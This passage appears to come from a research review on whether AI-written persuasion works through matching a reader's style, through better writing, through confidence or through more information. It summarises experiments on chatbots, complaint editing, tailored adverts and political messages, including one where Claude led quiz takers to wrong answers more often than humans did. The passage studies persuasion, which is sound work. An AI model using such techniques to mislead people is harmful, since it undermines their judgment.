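Changing one category at a time can show which features of a reader's style are worth copying. If adolescents had preferred messages that matched them on emotional words but not on pronouns, a designer would know to match emotional words. But each change is small. The LSM score averages nine categories, so even taking one category from no match to a perfect match raises the score by only 0.11. The researchers acknowledge that this approach makes the experiment more transparent but the resemblance weaker. A reader might respond to a text that sounds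 like them in every respect, yet not notice a change in pronoun rate alone.

The study separates similarity from quality better than the lunch trial did. A simply worded message is close in style only to adolescents who write simply, so if the others prefer it too, similarity can't be the reason. The researchers found roughly this pattern for simple and positive wording.

### Arguments in the reader's style

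*Large-scale Linguistic Mimicry* (2024), a University of Chicago thesis, first found that GPT-4 mimicked linguistic style about as well as people naturally do when they talk to each other. It then tested arguments written by GPT-4 in a survey experiment. Arguments in a participant's own style were no more effective than general ones.

The human benchmark is fairly low, because people in conversation adapt to each other only partly and some of their apparent matching comes from the length of their replies. So a model could equal human mimicry and still produce text that its reader would never mistake for their own. The university restricts access to the full thesis, so outsiders can't check how many people took part or how large a difference the experiment could have detected. The thesis's result agrees with the lunch trial's but adds only limited evidence.

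*Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compared matching people's style with avoiding it in live debates. Twenty people each held six short debates with chatbots that ran on GPT-4o-mini, on topics such as whether 21 should be the legal driving age worldwide. Participants marked their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their view in at least 30 words, and then debated a chatbot that took the other side. The chatbot imitated their style in three debates and avoided it in the other three. Afterwards, participants marked their agreement again.

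| Average result | Chatbot that matched | Chatbot that avoided matching |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side, in points | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.08 | 2.79 |
| "I was persuaded by the system", from 1 to 5 | 2.84 | 2.53 |
| Understood its arguments, from 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| Found the conversation mentally demanding, from 1 to 5 | 2.11 | 2.74 |

People felt slightly more persuaded by the chatbot that matched their style, but their views moved slightly further towards the other chatbot's position. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 20 participants only a very large effect would have been significant. The results for understanding and mental effort were significant, but they were two of eleven comparisons, and McMahon reports no correction for multiple comparisons.

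Those two results are the best evidence in this group of studies that familiar wording is easier to process. They also fit an earlier study by Spillner and Wenig (2021), summarised by McMahon, in which people reported less frustration and a lighter workload when a chatbot aligned its wording with theirs. But easier processing did not lead to more agreement. Participants who understood a chatbot's arguments better also trusted it more (correlation 0.63), but understanding had almost no correlation with how far their opinions moved (0.04). In debates with the matching chatbot, the people who trusted it most tended to change their opinions least.

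The experiment did not isolate the effect of style. McMahon aimed for LSM scores of 0.80 in the matching debates and 0.25 in the others, but the actual averages were 0.58 and 0.52. The chatbots differed much more in how often they repeated the user's words (0.62 compared with 0.32 on one measure). Having to reuse the other side's vocabulary makes it harder for a chatbot to bring up something new, and replies that introduced new vocabulary did better on ChangeMyView too. The chatbot that avoided matching could also adopt one of two personas, an analyst who kept to facts or a policy adviser who wrote formally about consequences for society. McMahon suggests that these personas made it sound like an expert.

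The effect of avoiding the user's style seemed to vary more between people. Five participants moved further away from the position of the chatbot that avoided their style, compared with one for the chatbot that matched it. McMahon calls the style-avoiding chatbot polarising, but with so few people, the result needs another experiment before it can be relied on.

### Assistants and companions that adapt

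Designers of voice assistants tried matching before large language models were common and reported some successes. In *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants*, Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues (2019) at Apple matched an assistant's chattiness to each user's. When asked about the weather, the assistant could reply "74 and clear" or give a long answer that advised leaving the jacket at home. A hidden experimenter rated the chattiness of each request from 1 to 5 and picked a reply of the same level. The 20 participants' trust rating rose from 4.00 before the study to 4.46 after it, a statistically significant gain.

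This result can't show that the matching caused the gain. People first rated the digital assistants they already used, then gave a second rating after trying a chatty assistant, a terse one and, always last, the matching one. They may simply have liked a new assistant that a person was secretly operating. The chattier replies also contained extra advice, so they differed in content as well as style.

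Metcalf and colleagues' comparison of the first two assistants is more informative. Talkative people generally preferred the chatty assistant and reserved people the terse one, which gives some support to the idea that people prefer a style similar to their own. However, 70% of participants preferred the chatty assistant although only 60% were chatty themselves, and preferences varied with the task. The way people talked was therefore a useful but unreliable guide to the style they wanted from an assistant.

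Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019), from the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research, automated the process and added a control group in *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*. Their voice agent matched users' pronouns, repetition, reply length, speaking speed, pitch and loudness, partly by generating ten candidate replies of similar meaning and choosing the closest in style. Thirty people talked to an agent for 15 to 20 minutes, half of them to a version that did not match their style.

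The two groups trusted their agents about equally. Hoegen and colleagues then divided users by conversational style. "High consideration" speakers leave longer pauses and speak more moderately, while "high involvement" speakers talk faster and louder and interrupt more. High consideration speakers gave the matching agent an average trust rating of 4.56 and the other agent 3.60. High involvement speakers did not trust the matching agent more. The researchers had predicted this pattern from earlier work, which makes it more credible than a subgroup result found by searching the data. Still, only 14 of the 30 users were high consideration speakers, five of them in the control group, and the difference between the two kinds of speaker was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079).

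Matching did worse in a larger and more recent experiment with a companion chatbot, a program designed for friendly conversation. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 American adults chat with GPT-4.1-nano for ten minutes. One version had fixed instructions to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". In the other, before every reply, software counted function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction, such as to adopt a casual and social tone. Users did not know which version they had.

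Participants rated the steady chatbot as more personal, more humanlike and more satisfying. They even thought it adapted to them more (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.74). Ratings of trust and rapport were also higher for the steady version, but these differences were not statistically significant. Brandt and Wang had registered the opposite prediction.

They propose that a style which changes with every message makes a chatbot seem incoherent, which they treat as a negative expectancy violation. Their experiment did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that matching makes the conversation worse for some people, because a user who types short, flat messages gets short, flat replies.

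It is also doubtful that the study compared more resemblance with less. The average LSM score did not differ significantly between the two versions, even though the steady chatbot was not instructed to match its users. Matching did decline over the conversation with the steady chatbot and held up better with the adaptive one. Because language models match users without instruction, they make awkward comparison groups. Brandt and Wang mainly varied whether the chatbot received one instruction or a series of changing ones.

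None of these three experiments measured whether users changed their opinions or behavior, and trust is a poor substitute for either. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people discussed a charity with one of eight chatbots, which had different mixes of traits but were not matched to the user. A person's trust in the chatbot helped predict their donation, yet people tended to donate more after talking to the pessimistic chatbots, which they trusted less and thought less competent. Critics of ratings warn about this pattern. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews this experiment and a similar one on emotional language, and notes that both changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

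### Sales agents and preferred styles

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Customer Service Chatbot Effectiveness*, studied how customers respond to warmth and competence in sales chatbots. Customers were more attracted to chatbots that communicated competently, and this attraction made them more inclined to buy. Warmth increased attraction only when the customer and the chatbot communicated in similar ways.

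This is one of the clearer positive findings for similarity, but only the warm style depended on matching the customer. A competent style helped without any matching, so it belongs with wording that is better for most readers. A shop that knew nothing about its customers would do best to sound competent, and one that could recognise warm customers might gain by being warm with them. The similarity here is in a broad trait, not in particular words or punctuation, and the study measured intention to buy rather than actual purchases.

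Another way to match style is to ask people which style they want. Asking avoids the problem of the private investigator who could not tell from a recipient's casual writing which tone to use in reply. Wyant, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*, plan to test this with 304 American adults recovering from alcohol use disorder. For 16 weeks, a language model will write each person a daily support message that draws on a program's estimate of their risk of drinking the next day.

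Some participants will get messages in the tone they said they preferred, and the rest will get messages in a tone that another participant preferred. This is close to the swap between Anna and Ben, so any difference between the groups should come from the fit between the tone and the person. Three other features of the message, such as whether it states the person's risk, will also vary independently of the tone.

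One weakness of this comparison is that two people may prefer the same tone. If there were four equally popular tones and the researchers paired people at random, a quarter of the comparison group would receive their own preferred tone by chance, and the measured benefit of matching would shrink by a quarter. It would shrink further if many people shared a preference. Most people in recovery may well prefer a message that acknowledges how they feel, so a single tone, written well, would suit nearly all of them.

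The main outcome is how many days people engage with the messages. Wyant and colleagues will also compare trust in the system and how many days participants drink. They planned to start enrolling participants in December 2025, and their funding runs until July 2029.

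## Is AI text persuasive because it matches the reader or because it is better written?

A language model can write something a reader prefers without any information about that reader. If it makes a message clearer, better organised and more polite, a reader who cares about any of these will like the result. That can look like matching, but the same message would also please most other readers.

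Research on complaints about American financial companies shows how easily these two explanations get confused. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US government agency, forwards people's complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the company involved and requires a response. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2025) studied whether ChatGPT helps people win these disputes. They posted the preprint in November 2023, revised it in 2024 and again in February 2025, and published a further revision in a journal in 2026. Their main finding stayed the same across these versions, but their explanation for it changed.

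### The alignment hypothesis

The 2024 version attributed ChatGPT's benefit to "linguistic feature alignment". One complaint handler may care most about clarity and another about a professional tone, and the person complaining can't know which their handler prefers. A language model improves many features of a text at once, so some of the improvements will suit whoever reads it.

This is alignment with what readers value rather than how they write. Nobody collected samples of the handlers' writing, so the research can't show whether similar wording persuades. The 2025 revision linked the idea to communication accommodation theory, but that theory is about speakers adjusting to a particular listener, and ChatGPT had no information about who would read the complaints.

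For their experiments, Shin and colleagues took 20 short complaints that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They asked GPT-4 for three separate edits of each complaint, one to make it clearer, one more coherent and one more professional, which gave them 60 edited complaints to compare with the originals. They chose these three features because people in a pilot study had most wanted ChatGPT's help with them.

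In the first experiment, 210 people imagined they handled complaints for a financial company. Each read five complaints about different problems and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. The edited complaints averaged 3.52 and the originals 2.78, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. All three kinds of edit raised the ratings by similar amounts.

Participants also rated the style of each complaint. Complaints that ChatGPT had edited for clarity scored higher than the originals for clarity (by 1.53 points), coherence (1.61) and, most of all, professionalism (2.23).

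### Did the edits have to suit the reader?

In the second experiment, Shin and colleagues recruited 400 people who had worked in finance and told half of them to judge complaints mainly by clarity and the other half mainly by professionalism. Each person read one original complaint and one of each edited kind. This comes close to the swap between Anna and Ben, because two kinds of edit each suited a different group.

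The table shows how much each kind of edit raised the likelihood of compensation, in points on the seven-point scale. The two figures marked "about" are approximations calculated from the published averages for each kind of edit and each group of readers.

| Edited for | Readers told to judge by clarity | Readers told to judge by professionalism |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | about 1.05 (matched) | 0.92 |
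| Professionalism | 0.90 | about 0.90 (matched) |
| Coherence | 1.08 | 1.17 |

Matched edits gained about 0.98 points on average, and the same two kinds of edit gained 0.91 when mismatched, so in the earlier notation *q* is about 0.91 and *m* about 0.07. With 200 readers in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.2 in either direction, so *m* may well be zero and is unlikely to be more than about a third of *q*. Coherence edits, which matched neither criterion, did at least as well as all the others.

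Shin and colleagues saw these results as support for alignment. They argued that an edit for coherence works on a reader who values clarity because it happens to make the complaint clearer too. To test this, they checked whether readers who rated a mismatched edit higher on the quality they had been told to look for also offered more compensation. Readers did so in all four comparisons, and each extra point for that quality was associated with 0.41 to 0.78 more points for compensation.

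That test is weak. Each participant read only one complaint of each edited kind, so the analysis could not adjust for people who give high ratings to everything. Participants were also told to base one rating on the other, which made a link between the two almost inevitable. And they rated only the feature they had been assigned. The hypothesis implies that clarity should matter less to readers told to care about professionalism, but those readers did not rate clarity.

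A larger problem is that the edits were too alike to test matching at all. In another pilot study, 490 people rated the same 80 complaints. The originals averaged 4.74 for clarity, 4.69 for coherence and 4.16 for professionalism, while every kind of edit averaged between 5.69 and 5.95 on all three. A fair test would need texts that are good in one respect and poor in another, such as these:

> you guys charged me twice on May 3. i want my $35 back

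> I write with reference to the aforementioned duplication, in respect of which appropriate redress is respectfully sought.

If readers who value clarity favoured a clear but unprofessional text, and readers who value professionalism favoured a professional but unclear one, matching would matter. ChatGPT's edits instead gave every reader a text that was better in every respect, so general quality is enough to explain why they all worked.

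### What the published version claims

In the journal article, *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) drop the alignment claim and the experiment that told readers which feature to look for. They instead attribute the benefit to a "presentation effect", meaning that a language model makes a complaint clearer, more coherent and more professional without changing its facts. They suggest that handlers rely partly on such surface cues when they judge a case.

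The article's main evidence comes from 1,134,512 real complaints submitted between March 2015 and March 2024. A commercial detection program estimated the likelihood that AI had written each one. The share it marked as at least 99% likely rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% by the end of the period. Companies offered some form of relief for 49.3% of these complaints, compared with 39.9% of those very likely written by people.

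People who use ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so this gap could have other causes. To help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of who uses it, the researchers used two predictors of AI use, measured in each person's zip code before ChatGPT's release: how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. This approach assumes that neither affects a company's decision in any other way. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

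The researchers checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that neither fact about the zip code predicted relief. This is reassuring, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. Using AI multiplied the odds of relief by about 3.7 in the 2025 preprint, but by about 1.4 in the article, which controls for the meaning of each complaint and corrects differently for who chooses to use AI.

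The data on real complaints can't isolate the effect of style either. The article controls for content by using a small language model to represent each complaint's meaning as 384 numbers. These numbers can distinguish a mortgage dispute from a credit-card dispute, but they may not capture details that ChatGPT may add when someone asks it for help, such as a date or a reference to the right law.

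The experiments are better evidence on style because the edited and original complaints had the same factual content. The edited versions again did better in three new or retained experiments in the article, which had 1,010 participants in total, but their advantage was smaller than in the two experiments in the 2024 preprint.

| Experiment | Participants | What they were asked about style | Gain from editing |
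|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version, first | 210 | Rated it after each decision | 0.74 |
| 2024 version, second | 400 with finance experience | Told to judge mainly by one feature | 1.01 |
| 2026 article, first | 301 | Nothing | 0.31 |
| 2026 article, second | 303 with finance experience | Nothing | 0.32 |
| 2026 article, third | 406 with finance experience | Nothing | 0.17 |

The first four experiments used the same 80 complaints, so the texts can't explain why the gains differ. The most likely reason is that asking people about style made them give it more weight. Among people with finance experience, the gain was three times as large when the researchers told them to judge by style. The 0.74 from the first experiment probably overstates how much good presentation would sway a handler who hadn't been prompted to think about it.

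The last experiment in the table used 50 new pairs of complaints in which the edited version was no longer than the original, whereas ChatGPT's versions in the earlier sets had been longer. The gain was roughly half as large, at 0.17, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.31. The drop could be due to chance or to the different complaints, but some of the apparent benefit of better writing may come from greater length.

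All these gains come from people saying how likely they would be to pay, with no money at stake. One pilot study gives some reason to trust such answers, because participants were more willing to compensate complaints that had won money from real companies than complaints that had not (4.75 compared with 4.20).

### Better wording or expected wording?

The complaints research gives good evidence that wording chosen without knowledge of the reader can persuade. It is less clear that the wording was better in general. Complaints to a government agency are formal, and a professional tone may have helped because handlers expect one. Real complaints to the bureau average about a ninth-grade reading level, compared with fifth grade for Yelp reviews.

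According to the 2024 version, the same polish might have no effect on social media, and in a message asking someone on a date it might make the sender seem to lack charm or human qualities. Clarity is more likely than professionalism to help in all three settings, but every edit in these experiments improved both, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

Polished wording can also change what a handler thinks of the sender. The 2024 version suggested that a complaint that sounds like a lawyer wrote it might get a better response because the company fears legal trouble. That would be an effect of style, but not of matching the reader or writing better prose. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling handlers that all the complainants had used ChatGPT to help write their complaints, which should make a lawyerly tone less alarming.

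### Confident wording

Good presentation does not guarantee that AI will persuade better than people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations), but the results varied considerably between studies. Researchers have since looked for the conditions under which AI is more persuasive.

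*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with either Claude or another person, without knowing which. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

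Quiz takers agreed with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The gap was larger when the persuader argued for a wrong answer (45.7% compared with 35.4%) than for a right one (88.6% compared with 85.1%).

Claude is unlikely to have won by sounding like the quiz takers. The researchers assigned people from the same pool to be quiz takers or persuaders, so the human persuaders probably wrote more like the quiz takers than Claude did. The human persuaders used about 14 words per question, in short sentences. Claude used about 70. Its sentences were twice as long and it used many more difficult words. Standard readability formulas rated its messages as harder to read, so simple wording can't explain its success either.

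Liu and colleagues looked for features of the chats that could make Claude more persuasive than people. A feature had to meet two conditions: it was more common in Claude's messages than in people's, and persuaders who used it more were more successful. They tested the number of words, positive or negative emotion, hedges such as "maybe", words for a high degree such as "deeply", and words for an extreme such as "completely" or "totally". When they considered all five together, only the extreme words met both conditions.

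This suggests that confidence helped Claude, but only a little, since the extreme words explain about 1.4 points of its lead of nearly 8. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but so uncertain that the true value could be zero. Claude also hedged less than people did, but hedging made no difference to whether quiz takers agreed.

The researchers did not vary confidence themselves, so extreme words may simply be common in messages that persuade for other reasons. They also counted the words without regard to context, so "I'm totally sure" and "I'm not totally sure" count the same. Extreme words were also associated with success for a second model, DeepSeek v3, but DeepSeek used them more often than Claude and overall was not significantly more persuasive than people.

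Hamilton's experiment on heroin found that much stronger wording barely changed attitudes. This is compatible with the quiz result, because a quiz question has a correct answer, and someone who doesn't know it can reasonably treat another person's certainty as a sign that the other person does. Certainty about whether heroin should be legal is not the same kind of evidence. Confidence is also partly a matter of content, since a persuader who says "definitely" instead of "probably" is making a stronger claim.

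A confident persuader may also lose more influence when its confidence turns out to be misplaced. Claude's lead over people started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question, almost entirely because quiz takers became less willing to accept its wrong answers. Their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had stayed at least 80% sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

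### The amount of information

The strongest evidence on why AI out-persuades people comes from political conversations. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuasion targets. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person. The researchers instructed the AI to prioritize information.

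The human opponents were much stronger than in most earlier studies. Some had finished in roughly the top 10% of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in attitude, compared with a chat about a neutral topic |
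|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

Before returning for the second experiment, the coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

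Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. The AI's lead over the coached debaters then disappeared (difference of 0.0 points, interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

If AI persuaded through better wording, it should have kept some of its advantage when writing 51 words at a time, but it had none against coached debaters. Matching the reader's style can't easily explain this result either, unless matching needs long messages to work.

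The restricted AI and the coached debaters both moved people about twice as far as randomly chosen members of the public had. The comparison is rough, because the public took part in a different experiment and the researchers set the limits to suit debaters. But it suggests that skill still matters when using 50 words, whether in choosing arguments or in wording them.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's longer replies worked because they contained more facts. Two results support this. Restricting the AI lowered people's ratings of how informative it was more than their ratings of qualities such as empathy, and conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. But neither result comes from varying the number of facts while holding length constant. A long, immediate reply might also persuade people by seeming thorough. Coaching led debaters to make about 1.6 more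 checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, but made them at most slightly more persuasive.

The AI's advantage was significant on all ten policies and in 46 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined. One general strategy therefore worked on nearly everyone, as ChatGPT's edits did with complaint handlers. Adapting to the individual may still help, because an AI in conversation can answer each person's particular objections. But that means tailoring content, and matching style added little or nothing detectable in the lunch trial and the Chicago thesis.

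### Wording and donations

A more appealing style doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *The Bots of Persuasion* and a similar experiment on emotional language, a chatbot's style affected trust but didn't consistently affect donations. A designer who chose the tone people trusted most could easily miss the one that raised the most donations.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as 18 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Replacing a canvasser with an AI changes the speed, length, content and tone of the conversation, so we can't tell which of these changes brought in the donations. Providing more information isn't an obvious explanation, because in the petition experiments it changed attitudes the most but produced the fewest signatures.

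## Does tailoring to personality, politics or motives work better?

Most research on personalised persuasion tailors messages to a fact about the reader, such as being outgoing, voting Republican or wanting a better job, rather than to the reader's writing style. The tailored messages usually differ in the reasons they give as well as in their wording. For example, a charity might tell a career-minded reader that volunteers meet useful contacts, and an altruistic reader that volunteers help society. If each reader prefers the version meant for them, the reasons alone could explain the preference.

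These studies are still relevant to style matching because they show how much a persuader gains by changing nearly everything about a message to suit the reader. If that gain is small, changing only the wording will probably gain less. This inference could be wrong, because an outgoing person may write terse messages, and an advert for extraverts would then be a poor match for that person's style.

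### Matching people's motives

The best evidence for tailoring comes from research on motives, meaning the goals, needs and values behind what people do. Joyal-Desmarais's doctoral dissertation, *When and How Do Message Matching Interventions Work?* (2020), pooled 4,228 effect estimates from 604 experiments. The published version, *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), extended this to 5,251 estimates from 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was about *r* = 0.20 in both.

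Here *r* is the correlation between receiving the matched message and being persuaded. A correlation of 0.20 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If we picked one reader of each message at random, the reader of the matched message would be more persuaded about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if matching made no difference. If 20 in 100 people volunteered after reading the comparison message, about 34 in 100 would volunteer after reading the matched one with an effect of this size.

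That is a large benefit for a change to a message, but it varies widely. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that about half of the effects are 0.20 or higher and about one in ten are −0.20 or lower, meaning matching made the message clearly less persuasive. They found little sign overall that unpublished failures had inflated the average. But in one common type of analysis, many results fell just inside the usual threshold for significance, which may mean that weaker results are missing.

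Matching messages to demographics has a much smaller effect. According to Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, earlier reviews of messages matched to characteristics such as age, or to beliefs about risk, mostly found average correlations below 0.10. A correlation of 0.10 would raise the number of volunteers in the example from 20 to about 26. *Does Character–Audience Matching Increase the Persuasive Impact ...?* (2025) tested 91 real campaign messages against sugary drinks on 692 people, and found no significant overall benefit when the people shown in a message shared the viewer's gender, age or ethnicity. Matching on gender did raise ratings among people who drank more of these drinks.

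One explanation is that it's hard to tell what people want from their age. A 60-year-old may volunteer to meet people, to learn something or to help a cause, and a photograph of another 60-year-old doesn't appeal to any of those motives.

A persuader can also match a message to the product, which requires no information about the reader. People mostly eat chocolate for pleasure and granola for health, so an advert can stress taste for chocolate and nutrition for granola. The meta-analysis grouped such studies with others that matched messages to the reader's situation. The average effect for this group was higher (0.22) than for matching to the person (0.17). Part of that gap may come from experiments that prompted a motive in participants just before showing them a message that appealed to it.

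### A gain from matching or a loss from mismatching?

The size of the effect also depends on what the matched message was compared with. When the other message conflicted with the reader's motives, the average correlation in the meta-analysis was 0.30, or about 0.63 standard deviations. When the other message was generic, the average was 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. These averages come from different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

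This complicates the swap between Anna and Ben, in which each reads the text written for the other. The swap isolates *m*, the benefit of the fit with the reader, only if a text meant for somebody else does no harm. If it puts the reader off, we need another term, *h*, for that harm. Provided that all the versions are equally well written:

- matched message minus generic message = *m*
- matched message minus a message matched to somebody else = *m* + *h*

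An experiment that makes only the second comparison can show a large difference even if *m* is zero, in which case a campaign could do just as well by sending everyone the generic message.

Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, measured the two parts separately. In their study, 1,101 Americans, spread evenly from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, each saw one of three adverts for an invented charity that aimed to reduce crime. In the liberal advert, the charity offered services such as education to people with criminal records. In the conservative one, it set up neighbourhood watch groups, and in the neutral one, it promised to meet community leaders.

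Their statistical model predicted that, compared with the neutral advert, the conservative advert would make moderate liberals like the charity 1.05 standard deviations less, while the liberal advert would make them like it only 0.07 more. Without the neutral advert, the researchers would have seen only the 1.12 gap between the liberal and conservative adverts. They could have credited all of it to matching, when about 94% came from the mismatched advert making people like the charity less. The matched advert did significantly better than the neutral one only among people with strong political views.

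The adverts probably make mismatching look worse than it usually is, because they described the charity's goals in openly political terms and the three versions promised different programmes. A liberal who dislikes neighbourhood watch groups would object to the charity's work however the advert was worded. A mismatch in wording alone would rarely cause so much offence.

The same paper reports an experiment in which 689 Americans imagined being asked to volunteer at a recycling plant. Every description of the work included drawbacks, and in six versions these threatened a particular motive for volunteering, for instance by mentioning the stigma of working with waste. Compared with the neutral version, attitudes were 0.86 standard deviations lower when the drawbacks threatened a motive that mattered a lot to the reader, and 0.57 lower when they threatened one that mattered less. Most of the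 drop therefore didn't depend on threatening the reader's main motives, and some of it may be because these drawbacks would bother anyone.

### AI adverts written for a personality

The best-known early evidence that language models can tailor messages comes from four studies with 1,788 participants, reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used short prompts. For example, they asked GPT-3 for an iPhone advert aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" or, for introverts, "reserved and quiet".

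Participants saw the two adverts side by side, rated which was more effective on an 11-point scale, and took a personality test. In the first group of 120, people who scored higher on openness to experience, conscientiousness or extraversion leaned more towards the advert written for people like them. Agreeableness made no significant difference. A second group of 471 showed the same pattern with smaller effects. The standardised effect fell from 0.40 to 0.29 for extraversion and from 0.36 to 0.16 for openness. Telling some of these participants that an AI had written the adverts for different personalities didn't significantly change the results. Across all four studies, 20 of 33 tests of matching were significant.

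This is good evidence that a language model can write adverts that appeal to different people, but weaker evidence that a company would gain by using them. The iPhone experiments compared adverts for opposite personalities, so they measured *m* + *h*. Participants also judged which advert was better, and someone can prefer one of two adverts without wanting the phone any more than before.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a similar pattern with real political adverts from the Facebook pool that Carrella and colleagues also used. In two samples, of 440 and 804 people, readers rated an advert as more persuasive when its appeal to open-minded people more closely matched their own openness. But the ten adverts covered different issues, so readers may have been responding to the policies instead.

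Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) came closer to separating the effect of wording from the effect of reasons in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. They recruited 618 participants through a Chinese survey platform and used GPT-4 to write pairs of messages, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it.

In the first study, GPT-4 wrote freely about smartwatches and flu vaccination. Matching worked in only one of four cases, vaccine messages written for conscientious people. It may have failed for the smartwatch because GPT-4 changed the reasons for buying the watch along with the style, and probably gave open readers a weaker advert. The version for down-to-earth readers mentioned health data, calls and payments, while the version for open and artistic readers called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it did.

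For the second study, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to mention the same main functions in both versions. People favoured the version written for their own personality in every case but one, by 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. The exception was smartwatch adverts written for conscientious people, where the effect was in the same direction but smaller and not significant.

Among the personality studies, this one gives the best support for tailored wording, because the main selling points stayed the same. But it doesn't test style alone. One smartwatch advert praised "refined craftsmanship" and the other a classic look, which are different reasons to buy a watch. The new instructions also told GPT-4 to avoid flashy language, so keeping the content the same may not be the only reason the results improved. Like the iPhone experiments, the study compared opposite adverts and had no generic one.

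The third study covered five more topics and found matching effects in 16 of 18 tests. Some versions also had broad appeal. Participants in general preferred the music festival advert tailored to extraverts, by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations from the midpoint of the scale, and the disaster relief appeal tailored to agreeable people, by about 0.5. They had no clear overall preference for bottled water, which isn't obviously linked to any personality trait.

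Tailoring the festival advert to personality would probably have given introverts the version they liked less. In all 18 tests, the gap between people high and low in a trait was at most 0.68 standard deviations. If about half of the participants fell on each side, the less extraverted half must still have preferred the extravert's advert, by roughly 0.3. Xu and colleagues attribute these shared preferences to stereotypes about the topic, which is closer to preferring expected wording than to preferring wording like one's own. Or a lively advert may just be a better way to sell a festival.

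Adverts that don't target a personality can also do well. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first compared AI and human adverts written for people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants chose the AI version 51.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. In a second experiment, the adverts used general techniques instead, such as citing an authority or saying that many people had bought the product, and 800 participants chose the AI version 59.1% of the time. This experiment used pictures as well as text, so we can't tell whether dropping the personality targeting caused the increase. Neither experiment measured the gain from tailoring, because the AI and human adverts in each pair were either both tailored or both untailored.

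### AI messages written for a party or a group

Political experiments more often include a generic message and measure people's opinions instead of their ratings of a text. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write with the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican, without naming the party. The 4,955 American participants read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. Each message came from GPT-4 imitating either the reader's own party or the other party, GPT-4 writing without a role, or a professional political consultant.

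Having GPT-4 imitate the reader's own party made little difference on average. When the message argued for a position, this moved people 1.7 points further on a 100-point scale than imitating the other party, and 1.2 points further than writing without a role. When the message argued against a position, it moved people 0.6 points further than imitating the other party, but 1.3 points less than writing without a role. None of these differences was statistically significant, and each was uncertain by about two points either way.

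There were exceptions on two issues, where messages worked better when they sounded like the reader's own party than when they sounded like the other party. The difference was 4.3 points for messages that called elections rigged and 3.7 points for messages against vaccine mandates, and both differences held up after a correction for testing several issues. But imitating the reader's party did not reliably work better than the plain version on any issue.

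Weak imitation may be part of the explanation, since readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the model may misrepresent what party members believe, or stereotype them in a way that puts them off. Even without a role, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants, by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 points when arguing against one.

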